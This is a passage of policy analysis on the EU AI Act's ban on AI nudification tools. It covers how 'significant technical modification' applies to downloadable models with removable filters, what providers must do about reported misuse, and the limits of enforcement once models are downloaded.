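The phrase "significant technical modification" matters most for downloadable models. Suppose a developer releases a model that can make fake nudes of real people and adds a filter that users can switch off with a small edit. The filter might be an adequate safeguard if regulators consider that edit significant. Otherwise, it may not be, and the developer would have to change the model itself. Fine-tuning a model on sexual videos looks more like a significant modification, so a developer that had properly filtered its training data would be in a stronger position.

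The recital says that a provider's response to reported misuse must be reasonable given how it released the system, and gives open-source release as an example. This suggests that regulators will expect a developer that can't recall its model to do less to correct misuse than a hosted service that can quickly update its safeguards.

Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, said it stops such images "at source", according to TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. That is fair for commercial apps. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services. But the ban can't remove a model that someone has already downloaded. William Fry explains that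 the AI Act largely exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, which leaves their conduct mainly to national criminal law.

The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, with comments open until 8 January 2027.
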